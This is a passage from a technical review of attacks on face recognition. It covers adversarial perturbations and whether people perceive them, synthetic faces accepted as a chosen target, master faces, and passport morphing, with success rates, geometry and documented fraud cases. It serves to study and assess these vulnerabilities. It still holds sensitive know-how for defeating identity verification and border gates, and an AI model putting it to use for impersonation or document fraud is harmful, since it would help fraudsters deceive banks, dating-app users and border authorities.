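They also tested how much the agreement depends on the wrong answers people could choose from. For example, a network had labelled an image of a glowing orange curve as a volcano. People found this label easier to guess when the alternatives were random than when they were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Over ten such images with four labels each, people agreed with the network 49.8 percent of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5 percent when they were similar-looking objects. Random guessing would give 25 percent. People seldom agreed with the machine even on images that several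 networks confidently gave the same label, which is direct evidence against the idea that whatever fools many networks will also sway people.

Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could decipher faint changes spread over every pixel, the kind most relevant to an uploaded portrait. They also distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but the output of a network that must choose a label can't show that difference. A human examiner would accept an impostor only if the photo looked to be of the right person, not merely like them.

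### Faint changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested changes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, with no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions showed the same thing, so what the photograph showed could not determine their choice.

They ran the test in three ways, each with nearly 400 participants. In the first, both versions showed a cat, one altered to look more like a cat to the networks and the other to look less like one. People chose the first version about 54 percent of the time, but they could have been choosing the sharper picture. In the second, the photograph showed something other than a cat. One version was altered to look more like a cat to the networks, and the other carried the same perturbation mirrored left to right. The third paired a version altered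 towards one category with a version altered towards another, and participants answered questions about both categories, such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. A general preference for clearer or noisier pictures can't explain choices that change with the question. In the second and third tests, people chose the version altered towards the category they were asked about roughly 56 percent of the time.

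The bias appeared even with a perturbation of two levels. At that size, people in the third test gave the answer the perturbation favoured in 52 percent of trials, while a network not used to compute the attack did so in 85.3 percent. This is good evidence that human vision picks up some of the signal in a faint perturbation, but far less than a network does. When participants had to name what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

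A further experiment gives some idea of what people and networks have in common. Participants chose pictures altered with a transformer over pictures altered with a convolutional network 60 to 63% of the time. The transformer's perturbations followed edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to choose the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

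Engineers can make a network more robust by training it to give the right answer on attacked pictures. An attack on such a network has to make larger or more meaningful changes, and these affect people much more. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared perturbations from robust and ordinary versions of one network design. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, without a visual mask, and chose among nine kinds of animal.

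At the largest perturbation size the study focuses on, perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, while those from a robust network led people to choose something other than the original animal about 90 percent of the time. When the perturbation was aimed at a particular animal, people named that animal 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same size limit, had no effect. Results were much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect doesn't require a very short glimpse.

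Gaziv and colleagues call these changes small, meaning small compared with the distance between two unrelated photographs. Their limit allows a root mean square change of about 20 levels per pixel value, ten times the level at which Li and colleagues could see noise in a portrait. Changes that large can add visible parts of a dog, so a person who then answers "dog" may be describing the picture correctly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) similarly reports that images that fool the best robust networks often fool people too, so the label used to count the network's mistakes no longer matches what people see.

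Robust networks are still a poor substitute for a human viewer. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which network's answer fitted better. People agreed with each of the four networks on 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the pictures it was tested on. The average had to be 50 percent because agreeing with one network meant disagreeing with the other, but a single network could have scored well above that.

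Seventeen other robust networks that had no role in making the pictures provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. People and robust networks evidently agree on many pictures, so the second step of the argument is partly right. But an optimiser that can choose its pictures freely will find many on which they disagree.

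### Tests with faces

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, altered human faces to make viewers take them for monkeys. Participants had at least a second to look and up to four seconds to answer. Perturbations computed on 14 ordinary networks were essentially ineffective on participants even at a root mean square change of about 28 levels, while a change of about 1.4 levels fooled the networks themselves.

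Another method worked much better. Yuan and colleagues fitted a network to the recorded responses of 22 face-selective neurons in a monkey's brain, then used that model to compute perturbations. At the highest level of change, people identified 64 percent of the altered human faces as monkeys, compared with at most 14 percent for blur, noise and other untargeted damage. An attack on human vision therefore seems to need a better model of vision than a face matcher. For making monkey faces look human, blending in a real human face worked best, at 77 percent.

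Telling a human from a monkey is a much coarser judgement than telling two people apart. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), the nearest test with actual attacks on face verification, measured whether people noticed the changes but not whose face they saw. It found no attack that always succeeded while escaping human detection. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a perturbation computed against face matchers makes people accept one person as another.

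*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing altered images of objects on human viewers, offers little evidence that attacks that fool more matchers come closer to fooling people. The number of networks an image fooled, from none to four, was largely unrelated to how easily people noticed its alteration. Because this result concerns only whether alterations are visible, it doesn't show whether they can change people's judgments of identity.

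### From a small bias to a wrong decision

Participants asked which of two omelettes looks more like a cat have to pick one, even if neither does at all, whereas a face examiner can reject both images. In an attack, the examiner also compares a face with a photograph of someone else, and the differences between the two people are usually much larger than the changes a faint perturbation makes.

A simple model shows how little a 52 percent preference might matter to her. Suppose that a viewer's impression of resemblance is a number that varies randomly around an average, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a viewer prefers one of two pictures 52 percent of the time, their averages differ by only about 0.07. Now take an examiner who wrongly accepts 10 percent of impostors, and raise her impression of each impostor's resemblance by that amount:

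| Preference in the two-picture test | Rise in resemblance | Impostors accepted before | Impostors accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52% (people, two levels) | 0.07 | 10% | 11.3% |
| 85.3% (network, two levels) | 1.48 | 10% | 58% |

The second row shows what would happen if she were as sensitive as the network. The first row probably overstates the attacker's success, because two versions of one photograph are easier to compare than two photographs of different faces, so the same 0.07 would have less effect. But people find strangers' faces hard to match, and an impostor who already resembles the victim needs only a small increase in apparent similarity. If the examiner accepted such a lookalike 45 percent of the time, the same rise would increase that rate to about 48 percent.

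Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a weak influence on each person could matter across a whole population, for instance through altered pictures of a politician. But someone using a false identity needs a particular examiner to accept it, so one or two extra acceptances in a hundred attempts are of little use to him.

The identity test suggested earlier for heavily edited faces would also suit faint perturbations, with the control pairs carrying the same perturbation upside down. Researchers would need roughly 9,000 independent decisions in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 11.3 percent.

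## Synthetic faces that a matcher accepts as someone else

An attacker who generates a whole new face has no original to preserve, unlike one who perturbs a photograph and has to keep it looking almost the same. The face can be of any age, sex or skin colour, as long as its template lies close enough to the target's. The matcher may then accept a natural-looking portrait as the target even though a person can see that it clearly shows somebody else.

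Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* that the geometry of templates makes it possible to synthesize faces that a matcher accepts as someone else. Their argument starts with a calculation about random directions and applies to pictures of people only under several assumptions.

### How close a family of templates comes to a target

Imagine a globe cut in half through its centre. The cut meets the surface in a circle, and every place on the globe has a nearest point on that circle. Templates lie on a sphere with many more dimensions, but the same kind of cut is possible there. Suppose that a template has d numbers, that the cut has k dimensions, and that θ is the angle between a random template and the nearest point where the cut meets the sphere. Then:

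average of cos²θ = k/d

This follows from symmetry. We can choose coordinates so that the first k axes span the cut. The squares of a template's d numbers add up to 1, and if its direction is random, no coordinate is favoured, so each square averages 1/d. The squared cosine between the template and its nearest point on the cut is the sum of the first k squares, which averages k/d.

With k = 128 and d = 512, k/d is 0.25, so the typical cosine is about 0.5 and the typical angle about 60 degrees. The threshold of 0.342 from the earlier examples accepts angles up to 70 degrees. The cosine has a standard deviation of only about 0.027, so almost every random template is close enough to some point on the cut to match it.

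The table also shows a threshold of 0.52. Kim and colleagues (*Breaking High Confidence*, 2026) estimate that two open-source matchers reach a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million at about that threshold.

| Dimensions of the cut, out of 512 | Typical cosine | Typical angle | Match at 0.342? | Match at 0.52? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.25 | 76° | No | No |
| 64 | 0.35 | 69° | Often | No |
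| 100 | 0.44 | 64° | Yes | No |
| 128 | 0.50 | 60° | Yes | Rarely |
| 256 | 0.71 | 45° | Yes | Yes |

Suppose that every template in a 128-dimensional subspace belongs to a man's face. A woman's template would typically lie 60 degrees from the nearest of these, and a picture of a man with that template would match her. The nearest template would be different for each woman, so the attacker would need a new face for every target.

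### From directions to pictures of people

The formula holds for random directions, but women's templates may not be random with respect to the men's cut. If they tend to lie farther from it than random directions do, the real angles are larger than the formula predicts. Real templates can depart from the formula in the other direction too. In the 2026 study, a 100-dimensional cut fitted to a large collection of faces had an average cosine of 0.64 with the targets, while the formula predicts 0.44. That cut covered faces of both sexes, so the result doesn't show how close a cut made only from men's faces comes to a woman's template.

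A further assumption, which the 2025 paper states as a conjecture, is that such cuts exist for attributes like sex or skin colour. A cut through the centre contains the opposite of each of its directions, so if one template on it belongs to a man's face, the opposite template should usually belong to a man's face too. It isn't enough for men's templates to lie near one another. Kim and colleagues generated faces from blends of directions within the cuts for men, women, and people labelled White or Black, and found that the faces kept the attribute. They conclude that the conjecture is true. The examples support it, but they cover only a few attributes and can't prove it in general.

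The attacker also needs a realistic picture that produces the required template. In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021) show that such a picture isn't guaranteed. They calculated nine templates that together matched about 92 percent of the people in a photo collection. But when they used a network to turn the templates into pictures, face-detection software found a face in only two, and the best picture matched about 2 percent of the people. Their network was small, and later image generators do much better.

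An attacker who doesn't know the target matcher has to work with another network, and so relies on a second conjecture, that if two networks blend the same suitable set of faces in the same proportions, a matcher will accept the two results as one person. Kim and colleagues tried 10,000 random blends. The matcher accepted almost all the pairs when the faces came from an attribute's cut, but far fewer when they were random photographs. This is evidence that separately trained networks arrange faces in similar ways, though it comes from a small number of networks.

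### Success rates on a commercial service

Kim and colleagues tested their faces on Amazon's face-comparison service. The service's default threshold is 80 on a confidence scale of 0 to 100, and Amazon recommends 99 for law enforcement. A generated face counted as a success only if the service accepted it as the target and software classified it as having a chosen attribute that the target lacked.

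The best result came from men's faces generated to match women, of which 93.87 percent succeeded at the default threshold and 13.70 percent at a threshold of 99. With other combinations of photo collection, attribute and image generator, the success rate at the default threshold was as low as 66.62 percent, and one combination had no successes at 99.

The high rates depended on scores that the service returned. Without them, the attack succeeded at the default threshold for 48 percent of male targets and 24 percent of female targets in one collection, and for almost none in the other. This fits the earlier evidence that an attack is often much less effective against an unfamiliar network.

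The rates with scores were even higher on a set of celebrity portraits, at 92.0 to 99.2 percent with the default threshold and 8.6 to 41.0 percent with a threshold of 99. Some of those celebrities may already have had the chosen attribute, which would make a match easier.

Kim and colleagues also made dating app profile pictures from their own selfies. The apps compared each picture with live images of the researcher setting up the profile, accepted the match and awarded a verification badge. In at least one case, the face in the profile picture differed in gender from the researcher. They did not measure a success rate in this demonstration.

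The dating profile reverses the usual impersonation, because the person in front of the camera is real and unaltered while the picture that other users see is false. A bank customer who uploads her own reference photograph could in principle do the same, but a romance fraudster gains more from it, because the badge indicates to potential victims that the pictured person exists. A moderator who compared the two faces would presumably notice a difference in gender at once.

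### Stricter thresholds

The 2025 attack mostly failed at a confidence threshold of 99. In 2026, Kim and colleagues reported a success rate of 92.8 percent at that threshold on the same service, for targets from a standard photo collection, and 95.2 and 96.9 percent on two others. The same attack produced the success rates of 33 to 89 percent mentioned earlier, against three open-source matchers at an FMR of one in a million. Nobody outside Amazon can say how a confidence score of 99 relates to an FMR.

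The one-in-a-million thresholds are estimates from repeated samples of 4,096 strangers' photographs. Each sample gives about 8.4 million pairs, so only about eight false matches determine its threshold. Averaging over 1,000 samples reduces the noise, but the photographs came from a different collection than the targets. At looser settings, where Kim and colleagues could compare the collections directly, this method often gave similar or stricter thresholds, so the success rates are probably not inflated.

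The attack succeeded 76.8 percent of the time against the network the attackers had used to compute the faces, and more often against two of the open-source matchers. Kim and colleagues attribute the higher rates to less evenly spread templates. When they tested a matcher whose training pushes templates apart, the success rate was 41 percent, compared with 85 and 89 percent for two matchers of the same size. The rate was 0.13 percent against a prototype from the 2025 study, which was trained to work at a stricter threshold. These results suggest that the spread of templates explains much of the attack's success, but they don't show how well the prototype would resist an attacker whose own network resembled it more closely.

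All these figures come from researchers at Hanyang University in Seoul. The two studies have different first authors, both named Kim, but share two authors, Seunghun Paik and Jae Hong Seo. The 2026 study adopts one technique from the 2025 study and finds that it helps, but doesn't rerun the earlier experiments. Neither paper reports a replication by an outside group.

Repeating an attack exactly may give different results, because the service changes. When the 2026 group reran an older attack from the same university, the attack succeeded for 21.1 percent of targets at the default threshold, down from 27.0 percent in the original paper. The group suspects that Amazon had updated its model in between.

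### What a person would see

Neither study reports asking people whether the generated face and the target were the same person. In the 2025 study, software checked only the attribute. An examiner would very likely reject a man's face offered as a photograph of a woman, so those images probably belong with the perturbed photographs, which a matcher accepts but a person rejects.

It is less clear whether the 2026 faces look like their targets. Kim and colleagues describe them as visually dissimilar, and in some of their examples the service scored the synthetic face higher than a second genuine photograph of the target. But the attack tries to match the target's template as closely as possible and doesn't require a different sex or skin colour, so some of the faces may resemble the target.

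Most of the faces in the 2026 study were also small, at 128 × 128 pixels. The success rate at a threshold of 99 fell from 92.8 to 53.9 percent with a generator that produces 512 × 512 pictures. Kim and colleagues submitted every image as a file, so the results don't show how well a printed picture would work in front of a camera.

### Master faces

A *master face* is a single face meant to match many people at once. An attacker who had one could try it on any account without knowing what the account holder looks like. The idea came from research on fingerprints, where small phone sensors read only part of a finger and different people's partial prints can match. Researchers measure a master face by its coverage:

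coverage = people in a collection whom the face matches, divided by all people in the collection

Shmelkin and colleagues used a program to search an image generator's output for the face that matched the most people. For each of three matchers, they ran the search on about 4,000 people and tested the resulting face on 1,711 others. A single face matched 17 to 22 percent of those others. Two of the matchers used a threshold with a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1 percent. Sets of nine faces matched 44 to 64 percent of the whole collection, but these sets were tested on the same people used in the search. They concluded that face authentication is "extremely vulnerable".

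*Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) suggests that master faces work because templates crowd together in some parts of the sphere, so a face in a crowded area is within the threshold of many people. The paper's own master faces support this. A search against one network produced boys, and a search against another produced elderly men. The networks' training photographs included few children or old people, so the networks had probably not learned to tell one child or one old person from another well. One master face matched men and women of several races and all ages, and an examiner would easily reject most of those matches.

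The disagreement began with *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022), which tested both groups' published images on six newer matchers. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, the average image matched between 0.01 and 0.31 percent of people, about as many as a stranger's photograph would be expected to match. The scores also followed nearly the same distribution as ordinary comparisons between strangers.

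### Why the results differ

The original experiments tested master faces on the same matcher used to search for them. Terhörst and colleagues tested whether such faces also worked on other matchers. They acknowledge that Shmelkin and colleagues never claimed theirs would. Nguyen's group, however, had said in an earlier paper, *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020), that master faces generalise in some cases. In the 2021 results, 16 of 36 attacks succeeded when the network design and training collection were familiar, but only one of 48 did when the design, the training collection and the people tested were all new. An attack counted as a success if the master face matched more often than strangers normally did, at thresholds that were often lenient.

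The age of the matchers also matters. Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf (2022), in *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, repeated their search directly against newer matchers, three of which Terhörst and colleagues had also tested. Nine faces now covered only 6 to 9 percent of the collection. Dividing by nine gives an average per face that one can set beside the results for the older images, on the same photo collection and at the same nominal FMR of 0.1 percent:

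| Matcher | Faces made for this matcher (Friedlander and colleagues) | Faces made for older matchers (Terhörst and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MagFace | 0.96% | 0.05% |
| ElasticFace-Arc | 0.77% | 0.07% |
| ElasticFace-Cos | 0.71% | 0.07% |

The comparison is rough because the two groups counted matches slightly differently and the first column uses the same people for search and test, but it reconciles most of the results. Master faces exist for newer matchers, but they are several times weaker than those for older matchers. Faces made for one matcher are also nearly useless on another, so an attacker would need access to the target matcher or a close copy of it.

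*Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) reports nine altered pictures of Albert Einstein that look identical but match different groups of people. Together they matched more of the collection than Shmelkin and colleagues' nine faces did on the same matcher. This shows that a master face can have almost any appearance. However, the experiment reused the older matcher and setup, so it is not evidence against Terhörst and colleagues' findings.

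Terhörst and colleagues also argue that master faces will become less effective as matchers improve. They imagine a matcher that separates everybody perfectly, and compare how many people fit on the sphere with how many one face could match. As templates get longer, the first number grows exponentially and the second much more slowly, so the share of people one face could match shrinks towards zero. They calculated this for up to ten dimensions and extrapolated to 512, and they recommend using the result only as a rough guide. Because they assume perfect separation, they also rule out the crowding that master faces depend on.

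The attack in the 2025 study doesn't depend on crowding in the same way. If templates were spread evenly in 512 dimensions, a fixed face would match a random person at a threshold of 0.342 less than once in a hundred trillion comparisons. But a 128-dimensional cut would contain a match for almost everyone, because the attacker could choose a different face from it for each target.

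## Morphs: one photograph that matches two people

Unlike a master face, which has to match people its maker has never seen, a morph has to match only two people, and its maker has photographs of both. One is a traveller who can't use his own passport, for instance because the police are looking for him, and the other is an accomplice with a clean record.

Somebody blends photographs of a traveller and an accomplice into one face, and the accomplice applies for a passport with the result. The clerk sees a picture that resembles the applicant and accepts it. The traveller then takes the passport to an automated gate, which matches his face to the photograph. The photograph has to resemble both people because the clerk would probably notice if the accomplice submitted an ordinary photograph of the traveller.

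The passport is genuine and nobody alters it after the office issues it, so it passes every optical and electronic check (Ferrara and Franco, 2022, *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*). The border's records will show that the accomplice crossed. The fraud depends on passport offices that let applicants supply their own pictures. *Face Morphing Attack Generation & Detection* (Venkatesh, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2020) reports that most countries did so. Applicants usually handed in a print, but New Zealand, Estonia and Ireland also accepted digital files for renewals.

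*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the attack to researchers. Its experiment was small, with 14 morphs made from photographs of eight people, but it showed that two commercial matchers were vulnerable.

### Documented cases

In 2018, a member of a German activist group obtained a genuine German passport with a photograph that combined the activist's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. The case appears in *International Conference on Biometrics for Borders* (2020), the proceedings of a 2019 meeting held by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The incident shows that a passport office can accept a morph, but not that Mogherini could have travelled on the passport.

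Police in Slovenia have caught people travelling on passports with morphed photographs. *Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2022) cites a September 2021 police report of more than 40 cases at Ljubljana airport within 12 months. The cases involved Albanian citizens and Slovenian passports, and someone was selling the route to Canada, through Vienna and Warsaw, as a professional service. A NIST presentation (2022) gives a similar total, over 40 since 2020, from a November 2022 talk by Matjaž Torkar, deputy commander of the airport police station. The two counts show no sign of growth over the intervening year, though both are minimums. The presentation also records a listener asking Torkar how the smugglers had found Slovenians who resembled their customers, which suggests that they chose accomplices partly for this resemblance.

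At the Frontex meeting, Uwe Seidel of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office said he knew of five to ten real morphing cases at borders. He thought the true number was higher, and said no central database of cases existed. A traveller who gets through with a morph looks like any other passenger, so police counts can show that the fraud happens but not how often.

### Blending, generating and searching

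The oldest way to make a morph is to blend two photographs. Software marks corresponding points on both faces, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and divides each face into small triangles between those points. It stretches the triangles until the two faces have the same shape, then mixes their colours. A *mixing factor* α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the second person contributes:

position of a point in the morph = (1 − α) · its position in photograph A + α · its position in photograph B

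colour of a pixel in the morph = (1 − α) · colour from reshaped A + α · colour from reshaped B

Suppose the corner of the mouth is 120 pixels from the left edge in A and 130 in B, and the skin there has a brightness of 100 in A and 200 in B. With α = 0.3, the corner of the morph's mouth is 123 pixels from the left edge and has a brightness of 130. Hair and ears usually have no marked points, so they don't line up and can leave a faint double outline. Badly placed points leave double edges around the eyes and nostrils.

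A morph can mix shape and colour in different proportions. Ferrara and Franco report an experiment on three commercial matchers with 560 morphs for each combination of proportions. When the morphs took half their colour from the second person but kept the first person's shape, the matchers accepted an average of 78.5 percent of them as both people. They accepted 3.1 percent when the morphs took half their shape from the second person but kept the first person's colour, and 1.1 percent when the picture was just the first person's photograph. The matchers evidently rely far more on the skin and the shading of features than on where the features are.

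A newer way to make a morph is to generate the face. A network converts each photograph into a code for an image generator, software averages the two codes, and the generator draws a face from the average. An early system, MorGAN, produced pictures only 64 pixels wide, while passport standards require at least 90 pixels between the eyes alone. Later systems based on the generator StyleGAN draw faces at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. One of these, MIPGAN, also adjusts the averaged code to preserve the identity of both people.

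*Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* (Andrews, Tanay and Griffin, 2019) describes two methods that start from a matcher's templates, unlike blending and plain averaging of codes, which don't require a matcher. One searches a large gallery of real photographs for the stranger whose template is closest to both people's. The other calculates the template halfway between theirs and uses a trained network to generate a face from it. The paper uses the term *multiple-identity image* for any picture that resembles several people, whether or not it is a blend.

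### Halfway between two templates

Templates of unrelated people are usually close to 90 degrees apart. Let a and b be two templates of length one at exactly that angle, so that their score is 0. The template halfway between them is their sum, scaled back to length one:

m = (a + b) / √2

s(a, m) = s(b, m) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707

The midpoint is therefore 45 degrees from each person. Both people match it comfortably at the threshold of 0.342 from the earlier examples, and also at the stricter threshold of 0.52.

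The same calculation works for more people. If n templates are at right angles to one another, their sum has length √n, and each scores 1/√n with the scaled sum. No template can score higher than 1/√n with all n of them, because the squares of its scores would then add up to more than 1, which is impossible when the n templates are perpendicular.

The best shared score is 0.354 for eight people, just above the threshold of 0.342, and 0.333 for nine, just below it. Up to eight unrelated people could therefore share one template, or up to three at the threshold of 0.52. Master faces can match far more people because some real templates are close together.

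### What the camera at the gate sees

The calculation compares the shared template with the photographs used to make it, but at the gate the matcher compares the template with a new picture of the traveller, who may have aged or changed his hair. Andrews and colleagues found that two pictures of the same person were typically 40 to 60 degrees apart on the matchers they tested, or scores of about 0.77 to 0.50.

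If a person's new picture scores g against his old one and is still at right angles to everyone else's template, his score against the shared template falls from 1/√n to g/√n.

| People sharing the template | Score with the original photographs | Score with new pictures, g = 0.8 | Score with new pictures, g = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.566 | 0.424 |
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.462 | 0.346 |
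| 5 | 0.447 | 0.358 | 0.268 |
| 8 | 0.354 | 0.283 | 0.212 |

At a threshold of 0.342, the number of people who can share a template falls from eight to five if g is 0.8, and to three if g is 0.6. At a threshold of 0.52, two people can still share a template if g is 0.8, but not if it is 0.6.

Andrews and colleagues measured the same effect without making any pictures. They calculated the exact midpoint for random pairs of people, then checked whether it matched a second photograph of each. It matched both people in about 95 percent of pairs with frontal studio portraits, but in only about 40 percent with varied photographs from the web. Passport and gate pictures are more like the portraits, which favours the attacker.

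A real morph also has to be a picture, and its template may not lie exactly at the midpoint. The clerk must also accept the picture as the accomplice, so an attacker may give the accomplice more weight. If templates followed the mixing factor exactly, a morph of two unrelated people with α = 0.3 would score 0.92 with the accomplice's original photograph and 0.39 with the traveller's. With a new picture of the traveller and g = 0.8, the traveller's score would fall to about 0.32, and the gate would not open for them.

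An accomplice who looks like the traveller makes this much easier. Suppose their templates are 75 degrees apart, too far for one to pass as the other at a threshold of 0.342. The same morph would then score 0.58 with the traveller's original photograph. If a new picture again multiplies that score by 0.8, the result is 0.46, which is above the threshold, so the gate opens.

### Counting a successful morph

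The simplest measure is the *morph acceptance rate*, the share of comparisons between a morph and a contributing person that the matcher accepts. This rate can be high even when none of the morphs would work, because the fraud requires a morph that matches both people. If each of 100 morphs matches the accomplice but not the traveller, the rate is 50 percent.

The *mated morph presentation match rate* (MMPMR) avoids this by counting a morph only if it matches everyone who contributed to it:

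MMPMR = morphs whose lowest score with any contributor reaches the threshold, divided by all morphs

Andrews and colleagues use the same rule, stated in angles. But the passport office and the border may use different matchers, and an attacker often doesn't know which ones they use. *Vulnerability of Face Morphing Attacks* (Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure called the *generalised morphing attack potential* (G-MAP), which can count repeated attempts and several matchers together and allows for pictures from which a matcher can't extract a template.

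The number of matchers can change the result considerably. Suppose that, out of five morphs, one matcher accepts morphs 1, 2, 3 and 4 as both contributors, and another accepts morphs 3, 4 and 5. Their separate rates are 80 and 60 percent, but only morphs 3 and 4 fool both, so the joint rate is 40 percent. All these measures also depend on the threshold. Unless stated otherwise, the results below use a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, which Frontex's guidelines recommended for automated gates.

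### Random pairs on three research matchers

Andrews and colleagues took portraits of 993 people and made multiple-identity images for 10,000 random pairs. They tested each image against a second portrait of each person in the pair. The gallery search and the generated images relied on a matcher called SENet-128. SENet-256 is closely related and shares most of its training, while LightCNN has a different design and partly different training data. The table gives the percentage of images that matched both people.

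| Matcher under attack | Found in a gallery | Blended | Generated from the midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SENet-128 | 8.6 | 37.2 | 76.9 |
| SENet-256 | 3.8 | 44.0 | 71.0 |
| LightCNN | 1.4 | 66.4 | 54.2 |

The gallery held about 2.8 million photographs, and Andrews and colleagues estimate that a 50 percent success rate would take about a billion. Real faces near the midpoint of two unrelated people are evidently very rare. When the researchers chose accomplices more carefully, keeping only the half of the pairs that SENet-256 scored as more alike, the success rate of blended images against LightCNN rose from 66 to about 77 percent.

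Morphs succeeded far less often at stricter thresholds. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the blended images matched both people in 3.6 to 19.7 percent of cases and the generated ones in 4.4 to 10.6 percent. That threshold would have been impractical for these matchers, because at that setting they rejected between 39 and 50 percent of genuine pairs among varied web photographs. Current matchers reject far fewer genuine travellers at even stricter settings, so a border agency can raise the threshold further than it could in 2019.

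### Commercial matchers

Ferrara and Franco tested three unnamed commercial matchers that had been among the best in NIST's trials. They used each vendor's threshold for an FMR of 1 in 1,000. The last column gives the average MMPMR over the three.

| Collection of morphs | Mixing factor | Compared with | Average MMPMR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIOLAB-1.0 | 0.5 | One photograph per person | 95.0% |
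| AMSL | 0.5 | One photograph per person | 92.7% |
| MorphDB | 0.3 to 0.4 | A varying number of photographs | 62.7% |
| SOTAMD, digital | 0.3 or 0.5 | Ten simulated gate photographs per person | 55.4% |
| SOTAMD, printed and scanned | 0.3 or 0.5 | Ten simulated gate photographs per person | 52.2% |

SOTAMD comes closest to a real border check, and it also uses carefully selected pairs of people. Its digital morphs fooled the matchers in 79.5 percent of cases at a mixing factor of 0.5 but in only 31.9 percent at 0.3. As the geometry predicts, a picture that favours the accomplice is more likely to be accepted at the passport office but less likely to pass at the gate.

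The attacker's chances also depend heavily on which matcher the border agency uses. At a factor of 0.3, one accepted 47.5 percent of the digital morphs and another accepted 22.3 percent.

For generated morphs, Ferrara and Franco cite the 2020 paper that introduced MIPGAN. One matcher accepted 64.7 percent of morphs from plain StyleGAN as both people, and 94.4 and 92.9 percent of those from two versions of MIPGAN. It accepted all the blended morphs used for comparison. Generating morphs saved the attacker manual retouching but didn't produce better matches than blending. Image generators and matchers have both changed a great deal in the six years since, so these rates are a poor guide to how well a current generator's morphs would work against a current gate.

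### Lookalikes and twins

If resemblance between the contributors helps, lookalikes and identical twins should make the most effective morphs. Ramachandra and colleagues blended 16 pairs of each and tested the morphs on ArcFace and a commercial matcher. For comparison, they also blended pairs from the same collections who weren't lookalikes or twins. The table gives the percentage of morphs that succeeded on each matcher, and on both together.

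| Contributors | Mixing factor | ArcFace | Commercial matcher | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookalikes | 0.3 | 90.6 | 93.1 | 84.4 |
| Lookalikes | 0.5 | 96.9 | 100 | 96.9 |
| Others, lookalike collection | 0.3 | 71.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Others, lookalike collection | 0.5 | 80.2 | 60.5 | 48.3 |
| Twins | 0.3 | 53.1 | 100 | 53.1 |
| Twins | 0.5 | 70.6 | 100 | 40.6 |
| Others, twin collection | 0.3 | 52.6 | 22.0 | 11.8 |
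| Others, twin collection | 0.5 | 60.4 | 91.8 | 45.7 |

On the commercial matcher, the mixing factor made little difference for lookalikes but a large difference for other pairs, as we would expect from the calculation for templates 75 degrees apart. Ramachandra and colleagues conclude that both matchers are more vulnerable to morphs of lookalikes and twins than to ordinary morphs.

For twins on ArcFace, the evidence is weak. At a factor of 0.3, the rate for twins was half a percentage point higher than for other pairs. At 0.5, the reported figures are inconsistent. If the commercial matcher accepted every twin morph, the joint rate should equal ArcFace's rate, but the joint rate is given as 40.6 percent and ArcFace's as 70.6. There were apparently 32 twin morphs at each factor, and 13 out of 32 is 40.6 percent, while no whole number out of 32 gives the 70.62 percent in the paper. The ArcFace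 figure may therefore be a misprint for 40.6, which would mean that ArcFace accepted morphs of twins less often than morphs of other people.

It is also unclear how much the blending contributed. The lookalikes came from an earlier study that had found them with face-recognition algorithms, so some matchers already scored these people as similar. The commercial matcher gave many pairs of twins scores as high as those of genuine pairs. Such a twin could often travel on the other's passport even if it contained an ordinary photograph. The natural baseline would be the share of unblended pairs that each matcher accepted, but the paper doesn't give it.

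### Do morphs transfer better than perturbations?

In principle, a morph should work even on matchers its maker has never seen, because it contains visible features of both people and any competent matcher has to respond to those features. By contrast, a perturbation computed on one matcher often fails on another because it exploits details specific to the first.

Much of the evidence suggests that a high score on one matcher carries over to another much better when the picture combines both faces. Blended morphs fooled three research matchers and three commercial ones, but this isn't strictly transfer, because nobody used a matcher to make them. The midpoint images of Andrews and colleagues are a better test. Their success rate fell from 76.9 percent on the matcher used to make them to 54.2 percent on LightCNN, so they kept about 70 percent of their effect. The gallery photographs, which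 showed real people other than the two contributors, kept only about 16 percent of theirs.

Andrews and colleagues attribute this to similarity between the matchers. The angles that different matchers measured between two pictures of one person had correlation coefficients of 0.88 to 0.94, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 for pictures of different people. The researchers say their results contradict an earlier survey, which had doubted that an image optimised for one matcher would fool a dissimilar one.

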